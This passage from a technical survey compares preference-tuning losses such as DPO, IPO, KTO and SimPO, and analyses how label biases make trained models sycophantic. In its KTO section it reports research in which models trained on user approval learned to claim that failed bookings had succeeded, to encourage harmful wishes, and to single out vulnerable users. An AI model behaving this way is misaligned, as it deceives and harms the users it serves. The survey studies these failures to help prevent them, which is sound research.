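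The shapes of the curves partly explain this. While margins are small, each smooth loss behaves like a squared loss, and the ratio of its curvature to its slope at zero determines how strongly it keeps the policy close to the reference model. The ratio is 1 for IPO and ½ for DPO, so DPO needs about twice the β to keep the policy equally close early in training. In a second test, the language model PaLM 2 compared 2,000 summaries. The losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. A comparison of DPO and IPO at a single shared β is therefore weak evidence of which loss is better, though some tests have found less over-optimization under IPO.

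These loss functions constrain the policy only on answers in the dataset. In the summarization runs, the policy's distance from the reference model on those answers rose with the KL divergence when β was large, but not when β was small. IPO's target sets how far apart the two answers in a labelled pair should move, but not how far the policy as a whole moves.

### KTO and single labels

All three losses need pairs of answers to the same prompt. Much of the feedback that a deployed system collects is simpler, such as a user's approval or disapproval of one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this simpler feedback. Their earlier experiment had suggested that pairs might be unnecessary. They gave an offline version of PPO a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one, instead of learned scores. It matched DPO on six of seven models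 and did worse only on the largest.

KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which describes how people value uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, each further dollar matters less than the last, and losses weigh more than gains. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with monetary gambles, the median person gave a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain.

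KTO applies this structure to a language model's answers. Let *r* be an answer's log-ratio, log(π_θ/π_ref), and let the reference point *z*₀ be the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The value of an answer is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

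and the loss is the average of λ − *v*, with λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones. Training raises the probability of a good answer and lowers that of a bad one, in each case relative to *z*₀. Suppose a good answer's log-ratio is 2 and *z*₀ is 1. With β at 0.1 and both λs at 1, the value is σ(0.1), or 0.525, and the loss is 0.475. If training makes the good answer more probable only by a crude change that also pushes up the KL divergence, *r* − *z*₀ stays where it was and the loss does not fall.

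Computing *z*₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy, and direct methods are designed to avoid that extra computation. Instead, KTO matches each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

KTO follows Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory more loosely than its name suggests, so the case for it has to rest on its results. It replaces their value curve with the logistic function because the original makes training numerically unstable. By default it sets λ_D and λ_U to the same value, which removes loss aversion, the theory's best-known feature. For most benchmarks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers, in total, between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones, so that gains count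 for at least as much as losses. They also say that people almost certainly judge the quality of text on a different curve from the one they use for money.

KTO has performed well against DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size, with GPT-4 as the judge. Without that step, KTO did significantly better on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, while DPO's answers grew much longer and tended to ramble. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. The largest gap appeared when they trained a version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback data. KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 40.0% for DPO and 39.0% for the model before either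 method was applied.

KTO also worked on unpaired data. With Mistral-7B, the researchers kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO's answers beat the dataset's own 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on full pairs. KTO can therefore do without pairs, though the gap doesn't show that it beats DPO, because the margins of error are nearly four points each. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers could discard up to 90% of the good answers and KTO still outperformed DPO, after they raised λ_D to compensate. But KTO is sensitive to its settings, and in the Zephyr experiment, raising λ_D from 1 to 2 cut the GSM8K score from 53.5% to 43.0%.

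Part of the explanation may be how KTO treats labels that look wrong. At a margin of −5, DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.993, close to the maximum. Under KTO, a good answer whose scaled reward is 5 below the reference point has less than 3% of the influence it would have at the reference point. The model therefore learns little from that answer, whether the label is a mistake or the label is correct and the answer is just hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisier data.

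The KTO paper supports its recommendation with a theorem about contradictory labels, but the theorem is weaker than it first appears. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, and β is 0.1, DPO's optimal policy still favours B when the reference model made B more than about 58 times as probable as A. Training with KTO increases the probability of A relative to B, but so does training with DPO, whose implicit reward ranks A higher. The theorem compares DPO's optimal policy with the direction of change under KTO, so it does not show that KTO would end up favouring A.

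### Dropping the reference model

Two further methods, ORPO and SimPO, train without a reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) set out both formulas in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds two losses together. One is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer, and the other compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers, where the odds of an answer with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). It thereby merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into a single stage. SimPO (simple preference optimization) keeps DPO's logistic curve but scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

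$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_{\theta}(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_{\theta}(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead. Suppose the chosen answer has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30. The rejected answer is more probable as a whole, but the chosen one has a higher average log-probability per token, −1.0 against −1.5. Averaging removes the automatic advantage that short answers have in total log-probability.

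SimPO needs no reference model, so developers do not have to load one or store its outputs. It also compares the policy's own probabilities, so its loss stays high until the chosen answer has a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. DPO's loss can be low even when the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability, because DPO measures change relative to the reference model.

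These methods' losses contain no term for distance from the starting model, and β no longer controls that distance. DPO's derivation from the KL-penalized objective of classic RLHF no longer applies. ORPO's supervised term keeps the policy close to the chosen answers, but SimPO has no equivalent. SimPO's γ shifts the logistic loss curve sideways but does not cap the gap between the two scores. The loss keeps falling after the gap exceeds γ, so training on a pair with a unanimous label still pushes the scores apart without limit.

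Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a small test of removing the reference model from KTO. Its score fell from 53.5% to 47.5% on GSM8K and from 52.6% to 51.6% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. ORPO scored 36.5% on GSM8K, below DPO's 40.0%, but 47.5% on BBH, above DPO's 44.1%. These figures come from the developers of a competing method and cover only one model and dataset, so they are not conclusive.

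### What no choice of curve can fix

IPO's derivation never invokes Bradley–Terry, so in that sense the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* is right to call IPO free of any preference model. But ρ is still a difference between two scores, one for each answer. Tang and colleagues point out that the score a squared loss learns is an answer's average chance of beating another answer from the data. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, all three have the same average, so the scores don't capture the cycle.

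Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even without a cycle. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. Each preference has odds of 3 to 1, and because score differences add up, the model must predict odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C. If the true figure is 75%, no scores can fit all three preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of failure by adding the log-odds around each triangle of answers. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The paper calls the average of the squared sums the triangle-curl, and shows that it puts a lower bound on DPO's loss that a larger network cannot reduce, provided the preferences and the model's predictions both stay away from 0% and 100%.

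Their bounds also show that the mismatch can add little to DPO's best achievable loss. If the data contain A, B and C equally often, it adds at most 0.011 in the example, compared with the 0.56 that remains on a 75% preference even with perfect prediction. A full cycle of 75% preferences could add up to 0.10. A higher loss does not necessarily mean worse decisions, since in the example without a cycle DPO could still shift the odds in the majority's favour for every pair. Wills and colleagues prove that a loss near the unrestricted minimum guarantees that a policy shifts the odds in the preferred direction nearly as often as possible. They do not prove the converse, and they caution that this kind of accuracy does not establish that the policy's answers have improved. Their theory also excludes unanimous preferences, the case that motivated IPO.

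Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the score difference but drops the assumption that a logistic curve links it to the chance of winning. The link can be any increasing curve, and its shape is learned from the data. In one of his three methods, training finds the best-fitting non-decreasing curve for each candidate policy, then picks the policy whose curve fits the labels best. The data can't determine the scale of the scores, because stretching the scores and adjusting the curve to match gives the same predictions. Developers must therefore fix how far the policy may diverge from the reference model, instead of choosing β.

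Kallus proves that this method converges on the best policy within that limit as the data grow. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the optimum, that the data cover the reference model's answers, and that they include enough varied comparisons among three or more answers to determine the scores. The method can be difficult to optimize because its loss surface may be rough, and Kallus describes his tests on synthetic data and a Qwen3 model as a proof of concept. An increasing function of a score difference cannot represent a preference cycle, so true cycles require another approach, such as Nash methods, which look for a policy that no other policy beats.

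### Matching the loss to the data

The choice of loss depends partly on the type of label. KTO suits responses labelled individually as good or bad, and ORPO and SimPO are worth considering when memory is tight. For ordinary preference pairs, DPO with a well-chosen β is a reasonable default, and IPO is worth trying when many pairs have only one judgement and training runs long. A policy can learn sycophancy under any of these losses, because none of them changes which responses the labels favour.

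| Loss | Assumption it relaxes | Data it needs | RLHF problem it claims to address | Does the evidence support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None; it keeps Bradley–Terry | Pairs | Complexity and instability of reinforcement learning | Yes, as regards simplicity |
| SLiC | The logistic curve | Pairs | The same | Partly: it is simpler, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found it behind DPO on Llama models of 13 billion parameters and more |
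| IPO | The logistic curve, and with it unlimited reward gaps | Pairs | Overfitting to labels that are unanimous or nearly so | In proofs and three-answer tests; Tang and colleagues found no clear gain on summaries once they tuned β |
| KTO | That feedback must come in pairs | Single answers labelled good or bad | Cost of comparisons; noisy or contradictory labels | Yes for cost; the evidence on noise is indirect |
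| ORPO | The need for a reference model and a separate fine-tuning stage | Pairs | Number of models and training stages | Yes for simplicity; mixed for quality |
| SimPO | The need for a reference model | Pairs | Memory use; bias towards long answers | Yes for memory; on length, Raheja and Pochhi say that all the methods still suffer |
| Kallus's methods | A known link between scores and choices | Pairs covering varied answers | Biased rewards from assuming the wrong link | In theory; the experiments are preliminary |

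## Faults in human judgements that no loss corrects

Every loss in the previous section takes the labels as given. If labellers tend to choose the answer that agrees with the user, then the more closely a policy fits their choices, the more often it will agree with users. The 2023 catalogue of RLHF's problems already included biased labellers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how such a bias leads to sycophancy in the trained model.

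### From biased labels to a sycophantic model

Their analysis starts from the optimal policy of classic RLHF, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(*r*/β) and divides by *Z(x)*. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let *A(y)* be 1 if an answer goes along with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Averaging *A* under each policy and subtracting shows exactly how much more often the trained model agrees:

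$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A(y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the reference model's agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than its corrections. (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimization.)

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 1.0 and every correction 0.5. With β at 1, the optimal policy agrees 29% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises this to 97%, even though the labels and rewards are unchanged.

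When the penalty is strong, the weight e^(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β, so the change is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)Δ/β, where *p* is the reference model's rate of agreement and Δ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. In this case, sycophancy on a prompt rises if agreeing answers score higher on average and falls if corrections do. A model that almost never agrees with the false claim hardly changes, because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero.

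Stronger optimization can turn a fall in the rate of agreement into a rise. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten scores 3, the other nine score 0, and every correction scores 0.5. Corrections then have the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.3, so a developer who compared only averages would expect agreement to fall. With β at 5 it does fall slightly, from 20% to 19.7%. With the stronger optimization of β at 1, it rises to 31%, because the exponential gives the rare high-scoring answers so much weight.

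The reward gap comes from the labels on pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and data are unlimited, the mean reward gap equals the log-odds that a labeller chooses the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. This average can be negative even when most labellers prefer agreement in most pairs. If labellers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11, and correction gets the higher reward on average. When the Bradley–Terry model fails, labeller bias still produces a biased reward if the bias is large compared with the model's errors on these pairs.

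Labellers might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when trained on labels from people judging answers to their own prompts than on labels from independent labellers, but did not test this.

Their experiments used factual questions from sources such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, with added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or the challenge "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then used a reward model to choose the best of *N* sampled answers. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the agreeing answers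 had the higher average score and fell on prompts where the correcting answers did, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so these results do not mean that human feedback always teaches flattery. That share might differ for answers that a model writes without being told which side to take.

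None of the experiments used DPO, and the theorems describe an idealized optimum of the KL-penalized objective. DPO has the same optimum only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the policy can represent the optimum, and the comparisons cover the relevant answers. If so, we can infer that DPO should amplify sycophancy on the same prompts and by the same amount. If these conditions fail, DPO could amplify the bias more or less than the formula predicts. A similar inference applies to IPO, because the covariance formula applies to any reward, including one fitted with a squared loss.

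### KTO trained on users' approval

There is direct evidence on KTO. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In each round, the current model talked to these users, the researchers used KTO to train it on the conversations that users rated especially well or badly, and the updated model began the next round. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation.

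| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing nothing about the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a first risky step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
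| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model already had safety training, and its behaviour was almost entirely acceptable except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, a variant of expert iteration, which retrains a model on its own most successful answers, gave similar results, supporting the researchers' view that the feedback, rather than KTO, caused the problem.

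A different loss would not have helped in the booking conversations. The user could not see that the tool had failed, so a thumbs-up for a false confirmation was sincere, and the label was identical to one for a real booking.

In a further test of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users were easily manipulated, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to use cues in the conversation to distinguish the two groups, and it encouraged harmful wishes in the vulnerable 2% while behaving well with everyone else. KTO had trained it to behave in the way that earned the most approval from each group.

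Mixing public safety data into the training data did little to remedy the problem, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings but led it to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

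Real users may differ from simulated ones, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in their advice setting unrealistic. The model also produced new answers in every round, so the results do not show how exploitative it would have become if trained on one fixed dataset. Still, they show that a model trained with a direct preference method, which has no separate reward model to exploit, can learn to exploit the users who give the feedback.

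### Raters who want different things

Some labels conflict even though nobody has made a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data used to fit the preferences, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

"Distributional Preference Learning" describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly need that information. Suppose 80% of users value the answer with the grant information at 0.5 and the answer without it at 0.6, while the other 20% value them at 1 and 0. The answer with the information has the higher average value, 0.60 against 0.48.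 But if everyone picks the answer they value more, 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, DPO with β at 0.1 would make the answer without the information about a million times as probable as the other.

With more than two answers, the pooled result also depends on which answers developers chose to compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time. B beats A 45% of the time and C every time, an average of 72.5%. B therefore gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, A would score higher than B.

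This rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who prefer A claimed to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 45%, and A would come first. The theorem applies to scores that can take any value. A DPO policy fits its implicit reward by the same likelihood, so a sufficiently flexible one should rank the answers the same way.

### How much value pooled comparisons can lose

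Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value users can lose when a method pools their preferences. They define the method's distortion as the largest possible ratio of the highest average value that any permitted policy could give users to the average value that the trained policy gives them. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get on average half the value they could have had.

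Each user in their model assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A parameter, here called κ to avoid confusion with DPO's β, controls how reliably users choose the answer they value more. With κ at 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

Some loss of average value is unavoidable when each user gives a single comparison. Suppose just under 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With κ at 5, the minority choose A over another answer 99% of the time, and the majority choose it 38% of the time. Overall, every answer, including A, wins half of its comparisons. A is worth about two and a half times as much as any other answer on average, but no method can identify it from these labels, however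 many users take part. This happens because a person who cares ten times as much about an answer cannot choose it ten times as often.

Gölz and colleagues compared how close different methods come to the best achievable distortion. They assumed one prompt, unlimited comparisons and a policy that can choose any distribution within a KL divergence limit, which makes DPO and classic RLHF equivalent. The table shows how the distortion of both methods grows when κ is large.

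| Method | No effective KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable from one comparison per user | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| Classic RLHF and DPO | At least about κ, at most of order κ² | Can grow exponentially with κ |

The exponential case arises when the dataset and the reference model favour different answers. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve answer C, which the reference model almost never gives. The KL limit keeps C rare, so the policy chooses mainly between A and B. But their scores mostly reflect how often each one beats C. A tiny group of users who love B can make it beat C slightly more often than A does, even if A is worth far more to users on average. Developers risk this mismatch when they reuse comparisons of another model's answers. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether the exponential loss can also occur when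 the dataset matches the reference model. All these figures are worst cases, so they are a poor guide to the loss on a typical prompt.

### Nash learning and its limits

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) abandons the idea that each answer has a score of its own. It uses a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. Training becomes a game in which two policies each propose an answer and try to have theirs preferred:

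$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by switching policies. Because the game is symmetric, no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. In practice, developers add a KL penalty or limit to keep both players near the reference model.

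Nash learning can handle preference cycles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the score-based models in most theoretical work rule out such cycles. For the three-answer cycle described earlier, the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives each answer a third of the time. Nash learning also removes the dependence on C in the example with the 55% majority, because A beats both rivals and so the equilibrium always gives A.

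Nash learning is more closely related to direct preference methods than its history suggests. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a simple version, in which the policy plays against itself, is equivalent to online IPO, which trains on answers the policy keeps generating. The policy therefore supplies the rivals each answer is compared with, whereas ordinary IPO uses a fixed set. The paper proves that this method converges but finds a possible source of instability, which it addresses with a stabilizing step.

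Aggregating judgements better does not correct the faults in them. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, that answer wins the game in Nash learning. With only two answers to choose from, Nash learning also gives the majority's answer about Pell Grants. In the three-answer example, it always gives A, which 45% of raters rank last. Its guarantee covers average value across the whole population, within a factor that grows with κ.

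Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use another preference model that can represent cycles. It assigns each answer a point in each of several planes. Within a plane, the angle between two answers determines which one wins, so three answers spaced evenly around a circle can each beat the next. The researchers trained this model and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the same data, then used each for reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges answers against a reference, the policy trained with the new model had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for the Bradley–Terry version and 40.3% for DPO. The two reinforcement learning methods also normalized rewards differently, so the preference model may not explain the whole gain. The result suggests that existing labels contain information that a single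 score discards, but a richer model trained on biased labels will also learn the bias.

Treating groups of users differently can reduce the value lost when users disagree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups. If half of users value only answer A and half value only B, any policy that treats all users alike achieves an average value of 0.5, but one that knows each user's group can achieve 1. Their algorithm trains one policy for many overlapping groups. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, it reduced the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08.

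Developers must define the groups in advance and know which group each user belongs to, both during training and when the model is used. Smaller groups require a larger total sample, because the error for a group depends on how many of the sampled users belong to it. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the original worst-case bound still applies.

Knowing more about users also brings a risk, as the model that exploited 2% of users showed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question designed to invite undeserved agreement. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. They changed only the prompt and did not test Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, but the result gives developers a reason to test for sycophancy when they adapt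 a model to individual users.

### Better labels and different rubrics

If the labels are at fault, the right response is to improve them. Recent results support this, but they also show how much of the problem remains afterwards.

The faults vary between datasets, so developers have to find them before they can correct them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets and graded those that contained a claim by the user. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected answer more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and many of the positive differences occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

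The datasets differed more for some kinds of claim. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own prompts, so its high figure fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data by type of claim.

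Rebalancing could help, but this work did not train models on the audited labels, so it does not show how much. Even appropriate agreement may teach a model that agreement in general earns approval, and sycophancy can also arise from data that look neutral.

Replacing human raters with a model that follows a written rubric moves the judgement into the rubric. For each of 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasized the value and another that emphasized its opposite. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric emphasizing social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then used a judge with each rubric to train Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning.

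After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of rubric, 36.9% with the second, and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. The researchers had selected these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and a random set of values had mixed effects. Rubrics clearly influence the result, but the ones that opposed these values reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one percentage point from the neutral level.

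Changing whose interests the labels represent had a much larger effect. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built new preference pairs for personal advice. For each prompt, a frozen copy of the model first identified other people whom the advice might affect. The model being trained then wrote several answers, some from those people's points of view, and the frozen copy simulated whether each of those people, and the user, would accept each answer. Each pair combined a chosen answer that everyone accepted with a rejected answer that at least one person vetoed. Training used DPO with an extra term that raises the probability of the chosen answer.

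When users stated an intention to cause harm, the share of clear responses that endorsed it fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. Another test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the share of posts in which the model sided with the poster fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. When two posts described the same conflict from opposite sides, the share of cases in which the model found neither narrator at fault fell from 62.9% to 26.6%.

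This is good evidence that a loss from the DPO family can reduce sycophancy when the labels count against it, just as KTO increased sycophancy when the ratings rewarded it. But substantial errors remain. The researchers trained separately for each of the four kinds of test, and the new labels came from the model's own guesses about what other people would accept. Some trained models also began answering as if they were one of those people, which took another round of training to correct.

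Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction. On prompts with a false claim, developers would subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer, just large enough to keep agreement from exceeding the reference model's level. In the first example above, the penalty would be 0.5 and the model would still agree 20% of the time. Developers would have to reliably detect both the false claim and the agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training. DPO has no separate reward to subtract the penalty from, so its users would have to build the correction into the labels or the loss.

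None of these remedies settles which users should prevail when their interests conflict. Better instructions can make raters more consistent, but low-income and high-income students will still need different answers. Collecting several comparisons from each person could reveal more about such differences if developers record who made each one and use a method that takes this into account.

### How these faults show in an audit

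Accuracy on held-out comparisons is the usual check on a preference model, but it is a poor way to find these faults. Held-out labels usually come from the same raters and contain the same biases, so a model that has learned to favor flattery may predict them better than one that hasn't. Auditors need information that the labels leave out, such as whether the user's claim was true or who gave the rating.

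| Fault | What to check | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Raters favour agreement | Pairs in which one answer endorses a false claim and the other corrects it | Positive average log-odds for the endorsing answer; more agreement after training than before |
| Users reward answers that mislead them | The model's claims against records of what its tools did | High ratings for claims that the records contradict |
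| The model targets vulnerable users | Answers to prompts like those used in training, separated by type of user | Harmful answers to one small group, with normal averages |
| Pooling hides disagreement | Repeated labels on the same pair, with raters' identities or groups | Groups with opposite majorities |
| Scores depend on the other answers compared | Scores refitted after removing or reweighting some answers | Two remaining answers change places |
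| Preferences form cycles | Log-odds added around triangles of answers | Sums far from zero |
| The rubric rewards agreement | The judge's scores for matched endorsing and correcting answers | Higher scores for endorsing a false claim |

General benchmarks can miss even severe cases. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models and often found no increase over the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences from the original model disappeared. Adding safety data improved the models' scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

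Developers can sometimes detect disagreement among raters even when they have not recorded who gave each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a preference model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but did not give the model this information. The model gave uncertain scores where the two aims conflicted. Penalizing that uncertainty also made the model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A developer using DPO could run the same check but would have to train a separate preference model.

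## Traits learned from the difference between chosen and rejected answers

DPO and its relatives use contrastive losses, which raise the probability of chosen answers and lower that of rejected ones. What the two sets of answers share largely cancels out, so the policy learns from their differences, including traits that no rater considered. Even accurate labels can therefore teach an unwanted trait if the better answers also differ from the worse ones in some other way.

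*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) shows how strong this effect can be by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4, because that method trains the model to imitate the answers it is given. Reversing the DPO pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and it hardly changed when both answers in each pair had three headings.

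### The reward that fits the pairs

The effect is easiest to analyse when one model, C, writes every chosen answer and another model, R, writes every rejected one. Let *p_C* and *p_R* be the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer. Given two unlabelled answers to the same prompt, the chance that *y₁* is the chosen one is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\Big)$$

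This is the Bradley–Terry model with log(*p_C*/*p_R*) as the reward. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that this reward best explains the labels. It measures how typical an answer is of C rather than R, and the answer's quality matters only as far as it distinguishes the two models. DPO's optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by (*p_C*/*p_R*)^(1/β).

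Suppose model C writes the chosen answers and model R the rejected ones. C uses headings in 60% of its answers and R in 30%, and the models are otherwise identical. At the optimum, DPO multiplies the odds of a heading by 3.5 if β is 1 and by about 280,000 if β is 0.1, though real training usually stops well short of the optimum. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed pair of models, guessing from such a trait alone whether an answer was chosen or rejected has an accuracy of 50% plus half the difference between the models' rates, which is 65% here. Collecting more answers from the same two models does not reduce this advantage over chance.

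### Length

Length is the best-known example. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations and on the Reddit summaries. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of β produced longer answers. People may have had good reason to prefer some of the longer answers, but a gap of 5–8% can hardly justify doubling the length.

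Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation then gives a loss with one extra term:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

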